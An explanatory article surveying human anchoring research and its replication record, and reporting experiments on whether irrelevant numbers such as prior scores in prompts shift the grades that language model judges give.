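# Whether irrelevant numbers in prompts skew language model judges and graders

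## Language model judges, reward models and numerical anchors

Developers of language models generate far more answers than anyone can read, so they use other language models to do much of the grading. A judge (also called a grader or evaluator) is a language model prompted to grade an answer. A reward model also scores answers, but its developers train it to do so and then use the scores to train a second model.

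The text given to judges and reward models often contains numbers that have nothing to do with how good the answer is, such as a date or a ticket ID. Since the 1970s, psychologists have reported that a number someone sees before making a judgment can pull the judgment towards it. They call the number an anchor and the effect anchoring. If irrelevant anchors also shift the grades these models give, an answer's grade depends partly on what else happened to be in the prompt.

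### From prompt to score

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a fairly typical scoring prompt. It contains, in order, a task description, a reference answer under the heading "Score 5", a rubric with one line for each score from 1 to 5, the original instruction, and the response to be graded. The judge must write feedback and end with a whole number from 1 to 5. A prompt like this contains many numbers before anyone adds an irrelevant one, and even the legitimate ones can distort scores. The team began the study after adding one example of a 4-point response to the prompt of a judge for a financial advice assistant and finding that the scores of unrelated responses shifted.

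Before writing each token (a word, part of a word or a digit), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, recorded the probabilities of the score digits when GPT-4.1 graded a piece of creative writing from 0 to 5. The digit "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074.

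There are two common ways to turn such a distribution into a score. One takes the most likely digit, here 5. The other takes the average of the possible scores, weighting each score *k* by its probability *p(k)*:

score = Σ *k* · *p(k)* = 5 × 0.926 + 4 × 0.074 ≈ 4.93

(This treats each digit as a whole score.) The average seems better than the most likely digit. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on answer pairs with known human preferences, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Part of the reason is that the most likely digit doesn't show how certain the judge was. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeMoE* that two judges can both print a 4 when one has put nearly all its probability on 4 and the other has spread it over 3, 4 and 5.

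In a test of anchoring, a stray number can shift probability from one digit to its neighbour without changing the printed score, so a researcher who records only printed scores will miss the shift. When two neighbouring scores are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can change the printed score by a whole point. Asking the judge to reason in writing first narrows the distribution. On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, using GPT-4o to score single answers on one dataset.

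### Single scores, comparisons and trained scorers

A judge can grade one answer alone (pointwise judging) or compare two answers (pairwise judging). The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) treats both as one function that takes *n* candidates and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and pointwise judging with tasks that need an absolute assessment, such as grading to a rubric or giving students feedback.

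Single scores are the more exposed of the two, at least on paper. A stray number that raised the scores of both answers equally would leave the choice between them unchanged, though a number attached to only one of them could still tip it. (Pairwise benchmarks also have an unrelated use for the word "anchor": in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* by Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), it means the fixed model against which Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare all the others.)

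*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses both a judge and a reward model to predict which of two websites people will prefer. The judge is an off-the-shelf model with a prompt and needs no training data. It judges every pair twice, with the sides swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The reward model has an added output layer that produces a single number, and it is trained to give the preferred website the higher number. With enough data from the same domain, a reward model can be more accurate than a judge and cheaper to run. It also outputs its score directly, without having to choose a digit to write.

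Judges and reward models overlap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes generative reward models, which write a critique that yields the score, much as a judge does. A judge can stand in for a reward model. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), the AlpacaFarm project used a judge's verdicts in place of human feedback when it simulated training on preferences.

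The effect of a shifted score depends on how the score is used. A benchmark ranks models by averaging scores over many answers, so a shift that affects every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Filtering is more sensitive to such shifts because it usually relies on an acceptance threshold, the lowest score at which a workflow passes an answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues set theirs at 4.0 to imitate a revision loop in which a rejected answer goes back for another attempt. With that threshold, a drop from 4.2 to 3.9 turns a pass into a rejection, while a drop from 4.9 to 4.6 changes nothing. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) deals with a judge that must approve each step of a running system, where one wrong verdict can affect everything after it. In training, the scores determine which behaviour the model being trained learns, so a distortion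 in them can carry over to that model.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

Anchoring got its name from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In an experiment they published in 1974, they asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to generate a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got 10 and 45 percent in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust too little.

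The number on the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the United Nations, which is why the result became famous, though some human anchoring effects have replicated better than others. The higher-or-lower question made participants consider the number as a possible answer rather than just see it. This procedure, called comparison-question anchoring, became standard, and *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses it on language models with the same question and the same anchors of 10 and 65.

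To compare anchoring across questions, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the units. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, supplied the method. They first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchors, and then set the low and high anchors for everyone else at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The anchoring index that researchers take from this work is the difference between the estimates under the high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel of fortune:

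(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the estimates were the same whichever anchor people saw. An index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did, as happens when everyone repeats the anchor. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human value at around 0.4 to 0.6.

Language models can fall at both extremes of the anchoring index. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B had a median index of 0.000 on general-knowledge questions, where it gave the answer it knew, and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. It did not show the intermediate anchoring seen in people, who lean on the anchor even when they know something about the answer.

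Some papers calculate the index differently. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) takes logarithms of the estimates and the anchors before subtracting, so that the index compares ratios, which suits quantities with no upper limit. For the wheel of fortune, this version would give ln(45/25) / ln(65/10) ≈ 0.31. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value, so their version does not show whether the estimates moved towards the anchor or away from it.

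The index has a more serious gap for judges. It detects a dose response, meaning a change that grows with the size of the anchor, but not a change caused by the mere presence of a number. Suppose a judge gives an answer 4.8 when the prompt mentions no earlier score, and 4.4 when it mentions one, whether that earlier score was 1 or 3. The index is (4.4 − 4.4) / (3 − 1) = 0, even though the answer's score fell by 0.4 points. An experiment on judges therefore also needs a condition with no number in the prompt.

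### Four kinds of number in a prompt

It helps to sort numbers by what the prompt reveals about where they came from.

Some anchoring studies use a number that the prompt presents as random. Huang and colleagues put "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, adapted the slot machine statement to use 64 or 79 and asked how old Gandhi was when he died. They then measured how much the probabilities of nine candidate ages changed. This technique would work equally well on the digits a judge model can give as a score.

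An incidental number appears in the prompt without any request to compare something with it. The slot machine's number is technically incidental too, but more often the number serves an ordinary purpose elsewhere in the prompt, such as a date or a document ID. How a number enters the prompt may matter as much as its size, so *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) varies whether the number is comparative, embedded or incidental to demonstrate how researchers' design choices can change the conclusion about anchoring.

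A prior score is a grade from an earlier evaluation that the judge can still see. It can stay in the prompt during a revision loop because nobody removed it. Kapetanovic and colleagues added a short block of metadata with an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score below 4.

Finally, the number can be an expected result, as when a prompt states that an answer contains three errors or deserves a 4. Unlike a prior score, this number need not come from an evaluation, because the prompt's writer can choose it freely.

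Experiments on judges have mostly used prior scores and other numbers that look informative, while experiments with openly random numbers have mostly tested estimates of quantities, such as the pelican's weight. Results from one group may not apply to the other.

### Bias, inference and obedience

If a slot machine moves a grade, that is bias, and there is not much to argue about. A prior score is harder, because using it can be good statistics. Say a judge's own reading of an answer comes to 4.5, and an earlier evaluator gave the same answer 3.5. If the two are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, the best combined estimate is the midpoint, 4.0. More generally, the weight that the earlier score deserves is

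*w* = σ²(own) / (σ²(own) + σ²(earlier))

where σ² is the variance of each evaluator's error. A judge that combined the scores correctly would have an anchoring index equal to *w*. So an index of 0.5 is ideal if the earlier evaluator was as good as the judge, and a plain error if the earlier score came from a random number generator. The right weight is smaller if the earlier score belonged to a previous draft, and there is little to gain from a score by the same model, which probably made the same mistakes.

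Kapetanovic and colleagues took the prior scores from a random number generator, but their prompt presented them as genuine. They say their findings concern whether judgments stay independent, and they do not claim "that models knowingly follow random values". A judge that marks an answer down in this setting may be responding sensibly to false information.

When the number in a prompt states the expected result, instruction following may also explain its effect. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a judge whose prompt announces a 3 may award a 3 because it treats the number as an instruction, regardless of the answer's quality.

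If a number in the prompt sways a judge through bias, misplaced inference or obedience, the judge's score is no longer an independent second opinion, but the remedy depends on the cause. Bias is a fault in the model. Misplaced inference may go away if the prompt's writer explains where the number came from or leaves it out. If the model is obeying an instruction, the instruction needs to change.

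One way to tell bias from inference is to test whether a model responds differently to numbers that seem informative and numbers that seem irrelevant. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* does this for factual estimates, with one index for anchors that the prompt frames as informative and another for irrelevant ones. The model's selectivity is the first index minus the second. A clearly positive value means that the model gives more weight to the anchors framed as informative. A value near zero is ambiguous, because a model that is strongly influenced by both anchors gets the same result as one that can answer correctly without them and is influenced by neither, so readers also need the two separate indices.

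## Which human anchoring effects survived replication

Psychologists use the word "anchoring" for several different experiments. In some, people have to think about a number before they answer. In others, the number merely appears on a football shirt or flashes on a screen too briefly to read. During the 2010s, research teams repeated well-known psychology experiments with much larger samples, and several famous results did not replicate. The classic anchoring questions produced some of the largest effects in these replications, but the procedures most similar to putting a stray number in a judge's prompt produced roughly no effect.

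Psychologists usually report these results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average estimates under the high and low anchors, divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

### Numbers that people have to think about

The anchoring index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman, who asked 156 Berkeley students 15 questions. One was about the length of the Mississippi, which is 2,320 miles. The median estimate was 800 miles among students who saw no anchor, 300 among those who first said whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who first compared it with 2,000 miles. The index is the difference between the two anchored medians divided by the difference between the anchors, or (1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70) ≈ 0.62.

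Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of the 15 questions. Their project, usually known as Many Labs 1, tested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. All four anchoring questions gave a statistically significant effect in all 36 samples, and no other effect in the project did. The original effect size was *d* = 0.93, and the replications ranged from 1.17 to 2.42.

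It would be easy to conclude that anchoring is even stronger than Jacowitz and Kahneman thought, but the two figures aren't comparable. The original *d* comes from an average correlation over all 15 questions in a different experimental design. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, went back to the raw data and found that the gaps between the high and low groups were smaller than in the original for every question. A smaller gap can still give a larger *d* if people's estimates are less spread out. The raw means also allow a rough anchoring index for each question:

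| Question | Number given (low / high) | Mean estimate (low / high) | Anchoring index | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 / 50,000 | 3,200 / 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 / 45,500 | 11,800 / 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 / 5 million | 1.03 million / 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 / 6,000 | 2,850 / 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

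Three of these four indices fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the range Huang and colleagues gave as usual for humans. The index for the distance question is lower.

A more serious problem is that Many Labs 1 dropped the comparison question. Instead of asking participants whether Chicago had more or fewer than 200,000 people, the researchers told them that it had more. That information is true, if not very useful, and a sensible person should take it into account. So the most impressive replication in the anchoring literature shows that people rely heavily on loose hints, but it doesn't test whether they rely on numbers that carry no information.

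The better evidence on the comparison question itself comes from smaller studies. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020) used the standard procedure and found robust anchoring. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) asked participants to compare thirteen random numbers with thirteen different objects on the same scale. When participants later estimated the objects, each estimate still leaned towards the number they had compared with that particular object, so in this study comparison was enough to make a random number an anchor.

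### Numbers that are merely present

The closest human experiments to those on dates or document IDs in prompts tested incidental numbers. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) showed people a picture of an American football player and asked how likely he was to sack the opposing quarterback in his next game. The player wore number 54 or 94, and people who saw 94 gave higher likelihoods. In another of their experiments, an incidental number shifted estimates of a product's sales (*d* = 0.30).

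*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the sales experiment. The project tested 28 findings, each in about half of its 125 samples, which totaled 15,305 people. The effect shrank to *d* = 0.04 (95 percent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.09). Even the top of that interval is less than a third of the original effect.

One published claim about incidental numbers was that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and his co-authors then ran three studies with Critcher and Gilovich's method and found no significant effect of incidental numbers on price estimates. This failure is more informative than the one in Many Labs 2 because the standard anchoring procedure worked well in the same research. Shanks and colleagues suggest that anchoring happens only when people explicitly think about the anchor. FORRT's *Incidental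 environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists both attempts as failures.

In 2020, Kvarven and colleagues compared large replications with meta-analyses of the same effects. For incidental anchoring, the meta-analysis gave *d* = 0.40 even after correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favor significant results). The blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) attributes the disagreement between the meta-analysis and replication to how the meta-analysis coded its studies. Its author recoded them using the test that each paper had used to claim an effect. The smaller studies then had clearly larger effects, a typical sign of publication bias, and the corrected effect was indistinguishable from zero. Of the published tests, 73 percent were significant, but the author's model of the literature put the expected rate at 6 percent, close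 to the 5 percent expected by chance.

One result in that reanalysis does hold up fairly well. In auctions of 1,477 classic cars, the price of the previous car predicted what bidders paid for the next one, with *d* of about 0.2. But bidders had just been paying attention to that price, which was for a similar item in the same currency, so it is more like a previous answer's grade than a shirt number.

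The experiments with thousands of participants deserve far more weight than anecdotes about incidental numbers, which can be much more dramatic. A commenter quoted on the LessWrong page recalls a forecasting workshop where about twelve people estimated the probability of an event. The organisers had printed a large number in the corner of half the sheets, where a page number would go, and a small number on the others. The commenter recalls that the two groups' average guesses differed by roughly a factor of ten. That may be right, but with about six people in each group, a couple of odd guesses could easily produce such a gap.

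### Numbers too brief to read

Mussweiler and Englich (2005) reported that perceiving a number can shift people's estimates even when they don't notice it. Their participants watched a string of letters for a minute while a number flashed ten times, for 33 milliseconds each, and then estimated the price of a mid-range car or the average temperature in Germany. The pooled effect was *d* = 0.69 in 76 people. A year later, Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen flashed 10 or 90 for 17 milliseconds before people estimated the probability that a lung disease would return to India. They found an effect only when participants had to answer quickly (*d* = 0.867), whereas Mussweiler and Englich had told theirs to take their time.

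In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021) tested which of the two was right about time pressure, and it seems neither was. When they repeated the car experiment with 165 participants, the group that got the high number gave lower prices on average (about €19,400, against €24,400 for the low number), which made the effect negative (*d* = −0.148). In the disease experiment, with 170 participants, *d* was 0.104 under time pressure and 0.226 without it, and neither was significant.

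The replications had flaws. The original materials no longer existed, and the pandemic forced part of the second study online. In the car experiment, participants could identify the flashed numbers slightly better than chance, so the numbers were not entirely subliminal. That should have made an effect easier to find, but the study still found none. The original results also looked fragile, with *p*-values of 0.041, 0.050 and 0.025, all close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Röseler and colleagues could not exclude a very small effect, but their pooled estimate ruled out anything above about *d* = 0.22.

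### Prices and social security numbers

In the best-known experiment with an openly arbitrary number, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay for it. Their answers could lead to real purchases, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Students with higher digits offered more for every product.

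The replications had conflicting results. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares them in detail. Bergman and colleagues (2010) used the same digits with 116 Swedish students and found significant anchoring for five of six products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) instead had 78 students generate random numbers on a computer, and found significant anchoring for none of six products. Maniadis and colleagues (2014) also failed to replicate a related experiment by Ariely's team, in which people set a price for putting up with something unpleasant. Field studies with real payments have found weak effects or none.

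One possible explanation for the earlier teams' conflicting results is the source of the number. A computer's random number is plainly meaningless, whereas people may half believe that their social security number has something to do with them. Ioannidis and Offerman suggested a version of this idea in 2020, after their own experiment, in which participants saw dice rolled, also found no anchoring. The LessWrong reanalysis reports the suggestion with some doubt, because it is hard to see what a social security number could reveal about the value of a bottle of wine. Yoon and colleagues tested the idea in experiments with 392 students, varying whether the anchor came from a social security number or a random number generator, and whether students took part as a class activity or in a laboratory. They found strong anchoring, about midway between the earlier results, and neither difference explained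 why the earlier teams had disagreed.

The effect tended to be larger in studies where the anchors overlapped more with what people would have paid anyway. An anchor far outside that range has less influence on the price.

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 price studies from 24 articles. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was moderate, and smaller than the early papers had reported. Effects were weaker when the anchor was random rather than apparently relevant, and when it was on a different scale from the price, such as the number in a restaurant's name. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference. The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons cannot establish what caused the differences in effect, and the experiments by Yoon and colleagues give particular reason to be cautious about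 the role of the number's source. Still, arbitrary numbers do seem to shift prices on average when people must first consider paying them.

### Prison sentences and loaded dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave legal professionals in Germany a criminal case and had them roll dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand. The dice were loaded, so the sum was always 3 or 9. The average sentence was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9. The anchoring index is (7.81 − 5.28) / (9 − 3) ≈ 0.42, about the same as for estimates of Chicago's population, even though these participants had rolled the number themselves and had professional training in the task.

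This may be the most alarming result in the literature, and it appears to have no published direct replication. Neither Many Labs project included it. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe a similar effect that the same team found with a different kind of poor source, a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12, an index of roughly 0.36. Other research finds that prominent numbers affect damages and prison terms, although by how much depends on the circumstances.

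Anchoring on sentencing demands in general has decent support. The narrower claim about dice rests on the original experiment. It is plausible, because the procedure made the lawyers consider the number as a possible sentence, and a random number that people have to consider can shift their estimates. But the 2.5-month difference is less secure than the results on Mount Everest.

### The fifty-year meta-analysis

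*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* brings together most of this literature, with 2,601 effect sizes. The 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one have an average Hedges' *g* of 0.825, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. If estimates follow a bell curve, this average means that the typical person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80 percent of the low-anchor group.

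Publication bias in this literature is "extensive", according to the published abstract, but the effect remains large after correction. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier preprint with nearly identical data, described the correction as making only a small difference. Both descriptions can be true if many unfavorable results went unpublished but the typical effect was too large for their absence to change the estimate much.

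Effect sizes varied widely, and about 94 percent of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error (*I*²). The average of 0.825 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular procedure, and the differences between procedures are more useful. The meta-analysis found reduced or null effects for incidental numbers, random numbers, and anchors from a different dimension, such as a weight before a question about a length. Effects were also smaller in studies with incentives or attempts at debiasing.

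Most of those comparisons are also between studies, so a randomised test is useful. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that varied several of these features. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor revealed less about the right answer or came with a debiasing instruction. It was stronger when the anchor was more extreme or people had a distracting mental task. A page break between the anchor and the question made little or no difference. Neither did incentives, which agrees with the price studies but not with the larger meta-analysis. People who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring.

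### How random anchors can be weak when the wheel of fortune worked

Random anchors have weak effects on average, but Tversky and Kahneman found a large effect using an openly random number from a wheel of fortune. These results are compatible because an anchor's effect depends on what the experimenter has people do with the number, as well as on where it came from.

Apart from the random source of its number, the wheel experiment had almost every feature that favours anchoring. Participants had to compare the number with the true value, both 10 and 65 were possible answers on the right scale, and few people know what share of the United Nations is African. Without the comparison, the procedure would be close to the shirt number case, and with a different scale it would use an anchor from another dimension, both of which are weak categories. A meta-analysis that groups studies by the source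 of the number will therefore mix strong procedures with weak ones.

The reduction is relative to an overall average effect of 0.825, so the effect of a random anchor could be half the usual size and still be easy to detect in a decent experiment. The statistician Andrew Gelman has used a version of the wheel question in class, telling each student on a slip of paper that a computer picked their number at random. He reports that the answers generally move in the expected direction.

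People's beliefs about the number may also matter, though the evidence is less consistent. Frederick, Mochon and Danilowitz (2013) found weaker anchoring when people took the number from the serial number of a receipt in their wallet than when it was part of the question. Glöckner and Englich (2015) found that sentencing recommendations from judges and prosecutors had more influence than a layperson's judgment in an unrelated case. Chapman and Johnson (1999) asked participants whether they had thought their social security number was informative. In one experiment 34 percent said yes, and in another 15 percent, but those people anchored more strongly than the rest only in the second experiment. A mistaken belief that the number is informative therefore can't fully explain anchoring.

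A six-digit ticket ID would be unlikely to influence people grading answers from 1 to 5. It is on a different scale, it is far outside the possible range, and nobody asks the grader to compare anything with it. An earlier score of 3 would be more likely to influence them because it is on the grading scale.

### Competing explanations

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for anchoring, known as insufficient adjustment, is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Epley and Gilovich later described the adjustment as a loop in which a person checks whether the current value seems plausible, moves it a step if it doesn't, and checks again. Someone who starts at 2,000 miles therefore stops at the upper edge of the plausible range, while someone who starts at 70 stops at the lower edge.

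The main rival is selective accessibility, a theory Mussweiler and Strack developed in the 1990s, which holds that the comparison question causes the anchoring effect. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles, you think of reasons why it might be that long, such as the number of states it crosses. Those facts are then fresh in your mind when you make your own estimate. This would explain why the comparison matters so much and why shirt numbers fail to influence estimates. But Harris and colleagues (2019) could not replicate one of the theory's key results, and the metastudy's results also fit it poorly.

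A third theory, scale distortion, holds that an anchor changes how large the numbers on a scale feel, without changing what a person believes about the object. If so, considering another number on the same scale should remove the first anchor's effect. Bahník designed his thirteen comparisons to test this, and the original anchors still had an effect.

Insufficient adjustment had survived longest, so Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, gave it a stricter test. They wrote the model as a formula. If a person moves away from the anchor in steps of equal size (the *strength*) with a fixed *pause* between them, then after time *t* the total adjustment is

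adjustment(*t*) = ⌊*t* / *pause*⌋ × *strength*

until the person has used up their maximum number of steps. (The half-brackets mean rounding down, because a step either happens or doesn't.) Suppose someone starts at 2,000 miles and moves down 100 miles every two seconds. After three seconds they have reached 1,900, and after seven seconds 1,700. Cutting people off early should leave their answers closer to the anchor.

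Time pressure did not increase anchoring in any of four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some number. The gap between answers under high and low anchors was 1,629 km for people in a hurry and 1,507 km for people with unlimited time, a difference well within chance. In another, 368 people saw what looked like a previous participant's answer and then had either seven seconds or as long as they liked to give their own. Anchoring was large in both groups and no larger under time pressure. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02.

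The other two studies changed how people answered, and neither found the usual anchoring effect. When 290 participants marked the distance between two cities on a line, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km, so they adjusted too far away from the anchor. When 60 participants chose between two possible answers, one of them closer to the anchor, the anchor had no significant effect on their choice. The team had planned for 100 people, and the results leaned slightly in the expected direction, so this is weak evidence that choosing protects people from anchoring. Still, it suggests that an effect on typed numbers may not carry over to other kinds of answer.

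The evidence against adjustment is not conclusive. The metastudy concluded that its results were most consistent with adjustment and with accounts based on noise, partly because a distracting task increased anchoring. But *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2022) found no such effect of distraction in three replications with 653 people, and forewarning people about anchoring did not reduce it. The simple version of adjustment, with steady steps in one direction, has failed, but even the team behind the 2025 test still thinks some form of adjustment model is the most promising way forward.

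Another explanation is that people are making reasonable use of a poor clue. According to the LessWrong reanalysis, a person who knows little about a quantity should give more weight to a number someone mentions, much as a language model judge should give more weight to an earlier score when its own reading is unreliable. This fits the weaker anchoring among people who know more, and it fits Many Labs 1, where the numbers really were clues. It is harder to reconcile with any anchoring on dice rolls, which carry no information about the quantity.

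Both adjustment and selective accessibility suggest that some people should be consistently easier to anchor than others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, using data from 41 studies and 9,825 people. How strongly a person anchored on one question barely predicted how strongly they anchored on another, with an average correlation of about 0.13. Even when anchoring is dependable in a group average, a handful of questions can be almost useless for measuring one person's susceptibility.

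### From robust to unsupported

The ranking below is based on how well each procedure has replicated, which does not always match the size of the original effect.

| Procedure | Original result | Later evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number offered as a hint, or put in a comparison question | Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995): *d* = 0.93 | Klein and colleagues, using hints: *d* = 1.17 to 2.42, significant in all 36 samples. Shanks and colleagues, using comparisons: robust effect | Robust |
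| Arbitrary number considered as a price | Ariely and colleagues (2003): effect on all six products, 55 students | Significant for five of six products in one replication and none of six in another; moderate average over 53 studies in Li and colleagues | Real on average, but uneven |
| Openly random number in an estimation task | Tversky and Kahneman (1974): medians of 25 and 45 percent | Still works in Bahník's comparisons; reduced or null on average in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* | Depends on the procedure |
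| Sentencing demand set by dice | Englich and colleagues (2006): 5.28 and 7.81 months | No known direct replication; related effects with other sentencing demands | Plausible, unreplicated |
| Incidental number | Critcher and Gilovich (2008): *d* = 0.30 | Klein and colleagues: *d* = 0.04. Shanks and colleagues: no significant effect in three studies | Unsupported; very small at most |
| Subliminal number | Mussweiler and Englich (2005): *d* = 0.69. Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen (2006): *d* = 0.867 under time pressure | Röseler and colleagues: *d* = −0.148 and 0.104 | Unsupported |

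## Earlier scores left in a judge's prompt

An earlier grade closely resembles the anchors that reliably shift people's judgments. It is a possible answer on the judge's scale, and it was often given to the same work or a previous draft.

### How an earlier score stays in view

The simplest case is a revision loop, in which software sends rejected answers back for another draft. The software may keep a record of attempts and scores. If it adds that record to the next prompt, the judge grades the new draft with the earlier scores in its context.

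In a multi-stage pipeline, the earlier verdict comes from a different model. For example, a cheap classifier might label every message for a stronger model to check, so the stronger model's prompt already contains a verdict before it produces its own.

In batch grading, developers put many answers into one prompt to avoid paying for the same instructions each time. The judge then writes its grades one after another. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Judged in Company* that a judge about to grade the twelfth of 25 answers has already read the other 24 answers and eleven of its own verdicts. A judge also sees its earlier scores when it scores one answer on several criteria or grades many essays in a single chat.

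Sometimes a prompt includes an earlier score on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method in which the judge first scores an example answer from the same category. The method then adds the example and its score to the prompt for every answer being compared, to help the judge use the scale consistently.

### Eight judges and twenty answers

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the main experiment on revision loops. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. They asked for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced any answers that came out uniformly excellent or poor. Each judge then scored the same 20 answers from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

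- **No metadata:** the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- **Revision notice:** the prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- **Prior score:** the prompt contained the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99.

The prior scores stopped at 3.99 because an answer with a 4 would have passed and left the loop. The answers were the same in all three conditions, so a judge that scored each one independently would have given the same average in each.

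The team made 100 calls for every combination of 8 judges, 20 answers, 3 conditions and 4 temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is). Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the prior-score condition with the no-metadata condition.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
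| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

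Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, but a drop of 0.025 on a five-point scale doesn't matter in practice. The small rises in acceptance for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance. Model size doesn't predict much here, since the smallest Llama model's results changed the most and those of the 8B and 70B models barely changed.

The intervals reflect differences between the 20 answers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's is wide because the effect on its scores varied a lot from one answer to another. More calls on the same answers would not narrow it. The experiment measures the effect on these 20 answers very precisely, but they are a small sample for predicting the effect on others.

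Acceptance rates did not closely follow average scores. DeepSeek-R1's scores fell slightly more than Qwen2.5 7B's, yet Qwen2.5 7B lost twice as many acceptances. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 points, so more than one in five verdicts went from pass to fail because of information irrelevant to the answer.

The drop in scores also varied with the kind of work. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code review. The set had only five code reviews, and a larger experiment on yes-or-no verdicts found code review the most affected of its three tasks, so it is only a guess that code gives a judge firmer evidence.

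### A switch or a sliding scale

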